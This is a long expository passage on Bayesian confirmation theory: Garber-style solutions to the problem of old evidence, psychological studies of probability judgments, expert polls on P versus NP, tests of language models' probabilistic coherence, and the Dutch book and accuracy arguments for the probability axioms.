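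Garber added "h entails e" to the list as another simple sentence. The three simple sentences h, e and "h entails e" have eight combinations of true and false. The probability axioms require certainty only of compound sentences that are true in all eight, such as "h or not-h". The new sentence is false in four of them, so a person can have any credence in it and still be coherent about these eight cases.

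So far, nothing connects the new sentence to entailment. Garber therefore added a condition based on modus ponens, the rule that lets a person infer B from A together with "A entails B". For any statements A and B in the original language,

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

A person must give no credence to cases in which A is true, A entails B and B is false. This requirement has sensible results. For example, someone certain that A entails B must be certain of "not-A or B", and someone who learns that A entails B and that B is false must reject A.

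Garber then proved that this condition does not bring back logical omniscience. Some coherent credences satisfy it and still give every sentence of the form "A entails B" a value strictly between 0 and 1, except when A is a tautology and B is a contradiction. The credence must then be 0, because A is certainly true and B is certainly false.

This theorem alone does not solve Glymour's problem, because the credences Garber constructed to prove it give no observation a probability of 1. Another theorem covers old evidence, where a person is already certain of e. Whatever credences strictly between 0 and 1 the person has in h and in "h entails e", there are infinitely many ways to set the remaining credences so that the condition holds and learning the entailment raises the credence in h. The exceptions are some special cases, such as when h and e contradict each other.

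In Garber's own example, the person is certain of e and has a credence of 0.4 both in h and in "h entails e".

| | "h entails e" is true | "h entails e" is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When the person discovers the entailment, only the first column remains possible. Their credence in h rises from 0.4 to 0.75 (0.3 / 0.4), although their credence in e has been 1 throughout.

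### Whether the new sentence still means "entails"

Garber's condition is so weak that it also holds for sentences that have nothing to do with entailment. Garber noted that it still holds if "A entails B" simply means "A and B". It also holds if "A entails B" means "not-A", since A and not-A are never true together. Garber's proof of the first theorem uses this fact, giving "A entails B" the same credence as a statement that contradicts A whenever A is not a logical truth. If "A entails B" means "A and B", learning it makes a person certain that A is true, but if it means "not-A", learning it makes them certain that A is false. So the condition alone cannot explain why learning an entailment should support a theory.

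The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1988) called Garber's response the main contender for a solution and set out to refute it. He later considered a requirement of conditional proof alongside the probabilistic version of modus ponens. In ordinary logic, conditional proof lets someone who can derive B after assuming A conclude that A entails B. Modus ponens only lets them use an entailment they already have.

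A rule of this kind is hard to add without losing the solution. One candidate would require anyone certain of "not-A or B" to be certain that A entails B. Garber rejected it because anyone certain of e is also certain of "not-h or e" for every hypothesis h. They would then have to be certain that every hypothesis entails e, even hypotheses about unrelated subjects, and would have no entailments of e left to discover.

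Garber's condition does not guarantee even some basic properties of entailment. It allows a person to be certain that A entails B and that B entails C while doubting that A entails C. Garber could have added rules against this and other odd combinations, but acknowledged that each further rule brings the theory closer to logical omniscience.

Howson reports that Eells pointed out another oddity in 1990. If U truth-functionally entails V, the axioms require credence 1 in "if U then V" but allow doubt about the simple sentence "U entails V". Garber had already addressed this in 1983, arguing that being certain that a statement is true differs from being certain that logic alone makes it true. Anyone still troubled could also require certainty about all truth-functional entailments in the small language chosen for the problem. This would do little harm, because the entailments that matter in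 science usually depend on mathematics that this language leaves out. Garber's approach still doesn't accommodate someone who is unsure about a long truth-functional formula, such as the one for the colouring problem with 7,825 numbers, because it requires certainty about every truth-functional logical truth in the chosen language.

### When learning an entailment should raise confidence

Garber showed that discovering an entailment can raise confidence in a theory, but not that it should have raised Einstein's. A person with the same credences of 0.4 in h and 0.4 in the entailment could assign a credence of 0.1 instead of 0.3 to both being true. The discovery would then lower the credence in h from 0.4 to 0.25. In general, it raises the credence in h exactly when the person thinks the entailment is more likely if h is true than if h is false. Garber could not find an informative description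 of the circumstances in which this is always reasonable.

Richard Jeffrey proposed such conditions in the same volume in which Garber's paper appeared. Let X be "T entails e" and Y be "T entails not-e", and suppose that the person is certain of e and unsure about T, X and Y. Jeffrey assumed that X and Y are not both true, that modus ponens applies to Y, and that

P(T | X or Y) ≥ P(T).

This means that learning that T has some definite implication about e, without learning which, would not lower the credence in T. Since e is certain, T and Y cannot both be true. All of the credence that T has within "X or Y" is therefore in the cases where X is true, so

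P(T | X) = P(T and X) / P(X) and P(T | X or Y) = P(T and X) / (P(X) + P(Y)).

The first fraction has the smaller denominator, so P(T | X) is greater than P(T | X or Y), which is at least P(T). Discovering the entailment therefore raises the credence in T.

John Earman objected that Jeffrey's inequality is too demanding. Suppose a person gives X and Y equal credence because they have no idea which way the calculation will go. The formulas then imply that P(T | X) is at least twice P(T), so nobody with a credence above 0.5 in T could satisfy the inequality. It is unclear why old evidence should be unable to support a theory that is already probable.

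Jeffrey defended the inequality with the example of Newton, who was encouraged to find that the theory of gravity had implications for the tides, even before he worked out what they were. Sprenger replies that this is a reason to work on a theory, not to believe it. A theory that makes more predictions can also be wrong in more ways.

Earman considered two other assumptions. One is that P(T | X) is greater than the credence in T given that T entails neither e nor not-e. Sprenger considers this too close to the desired conclusion. The other is that the person is certain from the start that T entails either e or not-e. Earman pointed out that this does not fit Einstein, who admitted in his 1915 paper that he had no proof that the solution he used was the only one.

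Learning that a theory T entails known evidence e can support T even when Jeffrey's inequality fails. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.4 in T. They think that if T is false, there is a 30 per cent chance that it entails e, a 30 per cent chance that it entails not-e and a 40 per cent chance that it entails neither. If T is true, it cannot entail not-e, because e is a known fact. Dividing that 30 per cent between the other two possibilities in proportion to their chances gives a true T about a 43 per cent chance of entailing e. By Bayes' theorem, learning that T entails e raises the credence in T from 0.4 to about 0.49. The credence rises because T might have entailed not-e, which would have refuted it. Yet P(T | X or Y), the credence in T given that it entails either e or not-e, is only about 0.32, so Jeffrey's inequality fails.

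Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, replaced entailment with explanation and brought in rival theories. As Eva and Hartmann describe the proposal, X now stands for "T adequately explains e" and Y for "T's best competitor adequately explains e". The solution has four conditions:

- T is more probable if it alone explains e than if neither theory does.
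- T is more probable if it alone explains e than if only its competitor does.
- T is more probable if both theories explain e than if only its competitor does.
- T is at least as probable if both theories explain e as if neither does.

Together these four conditions imply that learning X raises the credence in T. But Eva and Hartmann found that the conditions also allow a strange result: learning that T explains e but its competitor does not can make T less probable. For example, suppose T has probability 0.9 if both theories explain e, 0.5 if only T does, and 0.1 in the other two cases. These numbers satisfy all four conditions. If a person is 80 per cent sure that both theories explain e, 10 per cent sure that only T does, and 5 per cent sure of each remaining case, their credence in T is 0.78. Learning that only T explains e would lower it to 0.5. Eva and Hartmann show that this cannot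 happen if T is equally probable whether both theories explain e or neither does.

They then suggest a simpler account, based on the statement A, "T is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for e". In 1915 astronomers knew of other possible explanations of Mercury's motion, including an unseen planet called Vulcan and a ring of matter around the Sun, but these were no longer serious rivals. Einstein's derivation therefore made physicists more confident in A. If T has probability 0.8 when A is true and 0.2 when A is false, raising the credence in A from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the credence in T from 0.38 to 0.74.

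This account requires only that P(T | A) be greater than P(T | not-A), which is plausible. However, that inequality is mathematically equivalent to A supporting T, so it is at least as close to the desired conclusion as Earman's assumption was. The account also does not describe how a derivation should change the credence in A, the part of the problem that involves logical learning. Eva and Hartmann acknowledge that it is an empirical question whether scientists have definite credences in statements like A.

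Sprenger's own solution combines learning an entailment with the counterfactual approach. It uses the credences of an imagined scientist who understands the theories but does not know e and has not worked out every entailment. One of its conditions is that if T is false, whether T entails e has no bearing on whether e is true. Sprenger's example is Steven, who has had to cancel a ski trip. If Steven says the trip would have required buying a new winter jacket, this should not change anyone's opinion about whether he will buy one now.

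Suppose that the imagined scientist has a credence of 0.4 in T and, whether or not T is true, gives a probability of 0.5 to T entailing e. If T is false, e has probability 0.2. If T is true, e has probability 1 if T entails it and 0.3 otherwise. Learning e raises the scientist's credence in T to about 0.68, and then learning that T entails e raises it to about 0.77. Sprenger's model also implies that discovering the entailment adds no support for T when someone has designed T to fit e, because the entailment is then unsurprising.

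Sprenger also needs e to be not too probable when T is true but does not entail e. Eva and Hartmann object that people can have independent reasons to expect e. For example, a person sitting at a desk may be almost certain that it is sunny, although sitting at a desk does not entail sunshine. Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, argues more generally that Sprenger's solution and Hartmann and Fitelson's are either unsound or insufficiently motivated.

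The imagined scientist also differs from Einstein, who knew e all along. Sprenger's result applies to Einstein only if his actual credences in 1915 matched those the imagined scientist would have after conditionalizing on e. Nothing in the history guarantees this, because Mercury's motion had been known for half a century before there was a theory to assign a credence to.

It may be a mistake to look for conditions under which learning an entailment always supports a theory. No theorem guarantees that an observation will support a given hypothesis either, since that also depends on whether the person thinks the observation more likely if the hypothesis is true. Garber's model can explain Einstein's rise in confidence if Einstein had suitable credences beforehand. Whether he did is a historical question. Garber expected the details of such cases to fit the model but did not examine them.

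### Whether Mercury's motion was itself the evidence

Howson objects that Garber identifies the wrong evidence. Einstein and later physicists said that Mercury's motion confirmed general relativity, but Garber has to say that the discovery of an entailment did so instead. Statements about entailment can be translated into statements of arithmetic, so on Garber's view a fact of arithmetic can confirm a theory of gravity, which Howson finds bizarre. Howson accepts that the discovery made physicists more confident, but a drug could also do that, and nobody would call the drug evidence.

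By 2017 Howson had replaced the counterfactual approach with objective Bayesianism, which treats probability as a relation between statements rather than a person's degree of belief. The probability of e given a theory then depends only on what the theory and the other stated assumptions imply about e, even if everyone already knows e. Astronomers had measured the unexplained shift as 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5. General relativity predicts 43 and Newtonian physics predicts none. If the 5 is one standard deviation and the errors follow a normal curve, the measurement is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as probable under general relativity as under Newtonian physics. Even someone who had thought Newton's theory a billion times more probable than Einstein's would then strongly favour Einstein's.

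This is a good answer to the ahistorical question, provided that general relativity had a reasonable probability to begin with and Newtonian physics was its only serious rival. It does not explain what happened in 1915, because the calculation gives the same result before Einstein's derivation as after it. What a theory implies does not change when someone works it out. Howson replies that logical omniscience is no more of a problem here than in deductive logic, where nobody treats people's inability to recognise every logical truth as a reason to weaken the rules. But a theory of evidence for people to use has to allow for the time before they have found the proof.

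Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, offers a solution in which a person's beliefs are divided into fragments that are not all available at once. A physicist could then be certain of e in one fragment and assess the theory in another where e is not taken for granted. This explains how someone who knows e can still treat it as evidence, but it requires a way to determine which fragment a person should use.

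Glymour concluded, more radically, that evidence supports a theory because of a structural connection between them, and that degree of belief is "at best, epiphenomenal", a by-product that plays no part in the support. In Glymour's account, evidence supports a hypothesis relative to other assumptions that connect the two. Garber replied that such connections are too easy to find, because someone could invent an assumption that connects sociological survey data to almost any equation in physics. Degrees of belief are one way to explain why physicists should ignore that connection but take the evidence from Mercury seriously.

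### Checked cases and partial results in mathematics

Mathematicians also gather evidence for unproved statements by checking individual cases, proving weaker versions and showing that one conjecture follows from another. If the axioms settle a conjecture, a person who meets the strong version of logical omniscience already has a credence of 1 or 0 in it, so none of this work can change that credence.

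The calculation is the same as Glymour's. Let I be the statement that C holds for the first billion whole numbers, and suppose I is true. A finite computation can prove I, so P(I) = 1 and P(C | I) = P(C). In science, evidence gets probability 1 only after someone has observed it, but here I has probability 1 even if nobody has checked any of the numbers.

Mathematicians have gathered a great deal of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis without proving it. The hypothesis states that the nontrivial zeros of a particular function all lie on a single line. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many of them do, and by 2004 a computer had confirmed it for the first ten trillion. Under probability theory, none of this could have made the hypothesis more credible to a person certain of the axioms.

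Checked cases can also support a false conjecture. In 1919 George Pólya suggested that, for any n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. This holds for every n up to 906,150,256 and fails at 906,150,257. Someone who had tested the first 900 million cases would have had some reason to believe the conjecture, but probability theory requires a credence of 0.

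Garber's method can represent this kind of evidence if it treats C and I as simple sentences and requires only that P(I | C) = 1. Bayes' theorem then gives P(C | I) = P(C) / P(I), which is greater than P(C) whenever the person was unsure of I. The size of the increase depends on how likely C would be to survive the check if it were false. With a credence of 0.5 in C and a 20 per cent chance that C would survive if false, a successful check raises the credence to about 0.83. If that chance is 90 per cent, the credence rises only to about 0.53.

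Number theorists have reason to think this chance is sometimes high. A standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is too high for every x that anyone has checked directly. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that it must eventually be too low, and later calculations suggest that this first happens near 10³¹⁶.

The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to the student checking Peirce's law. Pettigrew treats both observation and calculation as ways of ruling out cases that were still possible as far as the person knew. Before the student starts the truth table, its four rows could turn out in 16 ways as far as the student knows. Each completed row rules out half of the ways that remain. If the student gives each row a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, their credence that the formula is a logical truth starts at about 0.66. It rises to 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9 as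 the first three rows turn out true, and reaches 1 after the fourth.

Mathematicians can also learn from a proof that one statement entails another when they have proved neither. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the modularity conjecture, a statement about equations called elliptic curves. Suppose a mathematician had a credence of 0.8 in the modularity conjecture and 0.6 in Fermat's Last Theorem. If conditionalizing on Ribet's result leaves their credence in the conjecture unchanged, Garber's condition requires them to raise their credence in Fermat's Last Theorem to at least 0.8. Under the standard theory, those two credences were already incoherent for anyone certain of the axioms, even before Ribet found the proof.

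## How people and language models treat equivalent statements

The link between the modularity conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem was hidden because it took a long proof to establish. Other logical connections are obvious once somebody points them out, yet people often assign credences that violate these too. Limits on computation directly explain only the failures that involve hidden connections.

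### Listing the parts of an event

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied obvious equivalences in *Support Theory* (1994). In one experiment, participants judged on average that 58 per cent of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Other participants judged three categories that together cover exactly the natural causes. They gave 22 per cent for heart attacks, 18 per cent for cancer and 33 per cent for other natural causes, which adds up to 73 per cent.

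According to support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. A person who compares a hypothesis H with an alternative A weighs the evidence that comes to mind for each, called its support, s. The judged probability of H is then

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Psychologists call listing the parts of H "unpacking". It can remind people of possibilities they overlooked or make familiar ones more prominent. Suppose "a natural cause" has a support of 58 and "an unnatural cause" has 42, so the first gets a probability of 58 per cent. If naming some diseases raises the 58 to 70, the probability rises to 62.5 per cent. Naming kinds of accident instead would raise the 42 and lower the probability of a natural cause.

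Doctors show the same effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors in training at Stanford. A randomly chosen half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition and that their estimates should total 100 per cent.

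"None of the above" on the short list covers the same cases as the last four entries on the long one. Doctors gave it an average probability of 50 per cent, but they gave those four entries an average of 69 per cent in total. They gave gastroenteritis an average of 31 per cent on the short list and 16 per cent on the long list, although the wording and the evidence were the same. Each doctor saw only one list, so the experiment cannot show that any particular doctor was incoherent. But random assignment makes the groups similar, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance, so the doctors' answers must have depended on the list.

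In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The averages were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent, a total of 164 per cent. According to support theory, the total exceeds 100 per cent because people give the outcome named in the question its full support but give the unnamed alternatives too little. For example, suppose four equally likely outcomes each have a support of 1 when named, but any three of them together have a support of only 2 when unnamed. Each outcome is then given a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3, and the four probabilities total 133 per cent.

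Redelmeier and colleagues tested the alternative explanation that people overestimate whatever a question asks about. They asked 149 medical students about the same patient. Half judged the probability that he would survive his hospital stay, and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78 and 21 per cent, which total 99. Support theory predicts a total of 100 when there are only two possibilities, because swapping H and A in the formula gives two fractions that sum to 1.

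Experiments that add up several judgments test additivity along with the equivalence rule. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky tested the rule more directly in 1997 by comparing single judgments. One group judged the probability that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and another group judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The median probability was higher for the second description.

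Unpacking can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. Twenty per cent recommended a brain scan when the description listed only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32 per cent when it also listed four more serious conditions. Both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible.

### Replications and reversals

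Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, ran a similar diagnosis experiment with 86 Dutch general practitioners. Unpacking "other" raised the total probability the doctors gave it in all three cases, whether they answered on a scale marked with numbers, words or both. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) found that unpacking also raised people's estimates of CO₂ emissions from travel.

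*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. The experiments described the same event in wordings that suggest different ways of dividing up the possibilities. "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week" suggests two possibilities, which pulls people's answers towards one half. "The hottest day next week will be Sunday" suggests seven, which pulls them towards one seventh. The replication mostly succeeded, but the effects were weaker than in the original, and one item and one study gave no consistent support.

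Naming examples can also lower the judged probability or make no difference. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 British and American students to judge how probable various events were. One event was that Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. Across all the events, the average probability was 56.2 per cent when the question gave no example, 57.3 per cent with a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") and 44.6 per cent with an atypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Students who memorised a list containing the atypical example, then answered the question without it, gave 55 per cent.

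Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that unpacking a category, or listing some of its members, can make it seem less probable when those members are atypical. For instance, people judge death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less probable than death from "a disease". The researchers suggest that people judge a category by its typical members, and that atypical examples can displace these. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which unpacking often made an event seem less likely. They argue that extra detail makes a description harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

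These decreases conflict with support theory, which predicts that unpacking a hypothesis never lowers its judged probability. They break the equivalence rule just as much as increases do.

Alternatively, the participants may not have read the descriptions as equivalent. Someone asked whether an Italian businessman will travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city" might think the question is about eastern Europe. In four experiments with 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, found that people gave lower probabilities to such lists than to more varied ones, such as "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city". To reduce the risk of misreading, the researchers added "as opposed to not travelling to any European city" to both versions.

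Some people seem to miss an equivalence that others notice at once. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024), Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves told 200 people that everyone had a 58 per cent chance of a flea bite that causes an infection. Some of them also read how the 58 per cent was divided among seven kinds of flea. Most of them still gave answers near 58 on a scale from 0 to 100, but a few gave very low ones and pulled down the average. The extra detail made no detectable difference among participants who mentioned the 58 per cent when they later explained their answers, but it made a large difference among the rest. That fits the idea that people correct such mistakes once they notice the total, although some may have invented their explanations after answering.

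Limited memory may cause many of these failures. *The Bayesian Sampler* explains probability judgments as estimates from examples that people call to mind, so anything that makes examples easier to recall raises the estimate. In one experiment, people estimated how many seven-letter words of a given kind appeared in four pages of a novel. They gave higher estimates for words ending in "ing" than for words with n as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has n as its sixth letter. On this account, limited computing power affects how people estimate a probability, even when seeing that one kind of word cannot outnumber the other takes almost no computation.

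### What experts believe about unproved statements

The best-known data on hidden connections are William Gasarch's polls on P versus NP, the third of which appeared in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. The share of respondents who expected P ≠ NP rose from 61 per cent in 2002 to 83 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019. Among the 2019 respondents whom Gasarch knew to have thought seriously about the problem, it was 99 per cent.

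These figures are based on votes, so they do not show that anyone had a credence of 0.88. In 2002, people replied by email, and 22 of the 100 answered "don't know". Nobody gave that answer in 2019, when people used an online form with set answers. The later format probably hid some of the respondents' doubts.

Even so, votes can reveal incoherence. Suppose the axioms of mathematics settle whether P = NP, and all 124 respondents in 2019 were certain of those axioms. Coherence would require them all to have the same credence in P = NP, either 1 or 0. If P ≠ NP, the 15 who voted for P = NP were incoherent, and if P = NP, the other 109 were. Any credence strictly between 0 and 1, like Aaronson's 96 per cent, is also incoherent under these assumptions.

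Answers to another of Gasarch's questions show that some respondents had such credences. People who expected P ≠ NP were asked to imagine three respected theorists telling them that the problem had been solved, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 17 said they would now expect P = NP. Gasarch would switch too, because a single clever algorithm could prove P = NP at any time, while a proof of P ≠ NP seemed a long way off. A coherent person certain that P ≠ NP would have stayed certain after hearing the news, so these 17 must have had some doubt.

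The poll also asked whether a fast quantum method for SAT would imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a series of ever larger problem classes built on top of NP, and it collapses if the classes stop growing at some level. In response, 40 people said yes and 40 said no. The answer was unknown, so nobody could have corrected the half who were wrong.

A few answers conflicted with implications that specialists know well. Two people expected P = NP but thought the polynomial hierarchy did not collapse, although P = NP would reduce every level of it to P. Gasarch thought they were confused.

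### Tests of language models

Researchers can ask a language model about related statements in separate conversations, so that it cannot adjust one answer to fit another. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that the models of the time often made incoherent probability judgments, with systematic errors like those people make.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Daniel Paleka and co-authors, sets out tests for language models that predict events. One test requires a model to give paraphrases the same probability, which applies the equivalence rule to obvious cases. Others require that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1, and that a statement's consequence be at least as probable as the statement. The tests measure some violations by the profit a trader could guarantee with a Dutch book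 against the model. For example, if a model gives a statement 60 per cent and its paraphrase 50 per cent, a trader can make 10 cents from a pair of $1 bets whatever happens.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models released more recently. A statement X is equivalent to "X and Z, or X and not-Z", so a coherent reasoner's credences satisfy

P(X) = P(Z) × P(X | Z) + P(not-Z) × P(X | not-Z).

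In one kind of problem, X is a claim that a news source has reported and Z is the statement that the source is careful. The model has to judge Z from the source's past record. Suppose it gives Z a probability of 0.6, and gives X a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.3 if it is not. It should then give X a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If it answers 0.7 when asked directly for the probability of X, it is inconsistent.

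Potash measured the gap between the two figures in log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). The gap between 0.7 and 0.66 is about 0.18. For some problems, Potash also asked every question in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". This separates gaps that persist across wordings from answers that merely vary. The results, from October 2026, are all in log-odds:

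| Model | Average gap | Persistent inconsistency | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The average gap is less than two percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The persistent figure can exceed the average because it gives more weight to large gaps. The persistent figure is clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, but there are too few data to rule out zero for the other three. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but many of Gemini's gaps persist whatever the wording, while GLM's answers mostly scatter around consistency, so averaging several of them should reduce its gap.

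The last column comes closest to a test of the equivalence rule, since the three wordings have the same meaning. It probably overstates the effect of wording, because language models usually generate answers with some randomness, and their answers might vary even if the question stayed the same.

All seven models were nearly consistent on the simpler, computer-generated problems that stated every probability, with average gaps of at most 0.055. Gaps were larger for claims made up of several linked parts, and DeepSeek was persistently inconsistent even when every number was given. The largest gaps came from problems that asked about such a claim and described the evidence only in words, where the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

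Potash found no sign that longer reasoning made the models more consistent, as it should have if they lacked only computing time. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 400 to 500 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while Grok, Gemini and GLM used 4,400 to 7,200. A model's answers to the same problem were also no more consistent when it reasoned for longer. This is weak evidence, since the models differ in many other ways. But a model given its own answers side by side would need only a little arithmetic to find the inconsistency, so these failures are much closer to the doctors' than to those of experts on P versus NP.

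Inconsistent answers were also less accurate. When the gap was above 0.5, a model's direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the true probability as when the gap was at most 0.1. Part of this difference is inevitable, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the true probability.

### Mistakes and norms

Logical omniscience is false as a description of people or of current language models. Their failures with obvious equivalences would establish this even if no theorem were hard to prove. These failures do not show that the equivalence rule is wrong as a norm, just as mistakes in long division do not show that arithmetic is wrong. Redelmeier and colleagues treat the doctors' answers as errors and advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities described in similar detail. Doctors can follow this advice and have good reason to, because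 the choice of list should not determine who gets a brain scan.

Similar advice would not have helped the respondents to Gasarch's poll. They could have made their credences in P ≠ NP more extreme, but nobody could have told them whether to choose 1 or 0. Measuring more people's credences would not settle whether the rule applies to them, because that depends on the arguments for the rule.

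## Whether the arguments for the rule bind a limited reasoner

Philosophers usually defend the probability axioms with one argument about betting and another about accuracy. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, and does not know that A and B are equivalent. Both arguments imply that this person is irrational.

### A certain loss and an avoidable error

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the Dutch book argument in the 1920s and 1930s. It assumes that someone with a credence of 0.6 in a statement will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, or sell such a bet for the same price. The person in the example will therefore buy a $1 bet on A for 60 cents and sell a $1 bet on B for 40 cents. If A and B are both true, the person collects $1 on A and pays out $1 on B. If both are false, neither bet pays anything. No other case is logically possible,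 so the person is certain to lose 20 cents.

The accuracy argument, which James Joyce published in 1998, measures how far credences are from the truth and does not involve money. A true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A common measure is the sum of the squared errors, where a lower score is better. The person with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 if both are true, and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 if both are false. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in each would score 0.50 in both cases, and so would be more accurate either way.

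A graph shows why the two arguments agree. The horizontal axis is the credence in A, and the vertical axis is the credence in B. The two possible cases are the corners (1, 1) and (0, 0), and a person's score is the squared distance to whichever corner represents the truth. Credences that obey the equivalence rule lie on the diagonal between these corners. Moving from any point off the diagonal to the nearest point on it brings the person closer to both corners.

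By de Finetti's theorem, credences in a finite list of statements avoid a Dutch book exactly when they are a weighted average of the possible combinations of truth values. In the example, those averages are the points on the diagonal. Joel Predd and co-authors proved in 2009 that, under a large family of accuracy measures, these averages are also the only credences for which no alternative is more accurate in every case.

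The accuracy argument sets a very strict standard for credences about mathematics. Someone who gives each possible value of a digit of π a credence of 0.1 has an inaccuracy score of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90. If the axioms of arithmetic hold in every possible case, only one value is possible, and a credence of 1 in that value and 0 in the others scores 0. Anyone less than perfectly accurate about the digit therefore fails the test. Dogramaci objects that accuracy and rationality differ. Someone who knows of no proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be accurate in being certain of it, but not rational.

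### Derivations that assume the rule

Savage's theory of 1954 derives credences from preferences among acts. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility with coherent credences. But Savage defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. If A and B are logically equivalent, "win $1 if A is true" and "win $1 if B is true" assign the same outcome to every state, so they are the same act. The theory therefore cannot describe a person who would pay more for one than for the other.

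The physicist Richard Cox took a different starting point in 1946. Cox assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. Let F be the function that combines these two numbers. Now take three statements, and let x be the plausibility of C, y the plausibility of B given C, and z the plausibility of A given both B and C. Applying F to "A and (B and C)" gives F(F(x, y), z), and applying it to "(A and B) and C" gives F(x, F(y, z)). The two statements are equivalent, so Cox required that

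F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

With some assumptions about smoothness, it follows that a suitable rescaling of the plausibilities turns F into multiplication, as in probability theory.

Almost anyone can see that these two statements are equivalent. But every truth-functional equivalence follows from a long enough chain of equivalences about as simple as this one. A reasoner who respected every simple equivalence would therefore respect every truth-functional equivalence, including those that take a SAT solver days to establish.

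Van Horn (2017) replaces Cox's assumptions with four requirements, each of which preserves some property of truth-functional logic. Together they imply that the probability of a statement given a premise is the fraction of the truth-table rows satisfying the premise in which the statement is also true. Equivalent statements are true in the same rows, so they get the same probability. Calculating this probability exactly requires counting satisfying rows, which can be harder than SAT.

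The physicist E. T. Jaynes built on Cox's work. *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* (2011) lists Jaynes's requirements: degrees of plausibility must be real numbers, agree qualitatively with common sense, and be consistent. Consistency includes the requirements that different ways of reaching a conclusion give the same result and that a reasoner represent "equivalent states of knowledge" by equal plausibilities.

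That last requirement differs from the equivalence rule, though the two sound alike. It applies when a person has the same knowledge about two statements. For example, someone who knows only that an urn contains ten numbered balls has no more reason to expect ball 3 to be drawn than ball 7, and so should give each a probability of a tenth. The requirement does not cover someone who has more evidence for A than for B and has not noticed that they are equivalent, because that person's knowledge about each is different. Jaynes's derivation includes the equivalence rule separately, through a more basic axiom that two statements are equally plausible if one is true exactly when the other is.

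### What the bookmaker knows

Hacking answered the Dutch book argument by saying that a bookmaker who knows more than a bettor can always win. Suppose a bettor has a credence of 0.6 that the runner in red will win a race and 0.4 that the mayor's brother will win, without knowing that they are the same person. A bookmaker who knows this can sell the bettor a $1 bet on the runner in red for 60 cents, buy a $1 bet on the mayor's brother from the bettor for 40 cents, and make 20 cents whoever wins.

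We would not call this bettor irrational, since they only lack a piece of information. The standard theory also allows their credences, because the runner in red and the mayor's brother are different people in some logically possible worlds. But a bookmaker also needs information that the bettor lacks to exploit the credences in A and B, and mathematicians may have taken years to find it.

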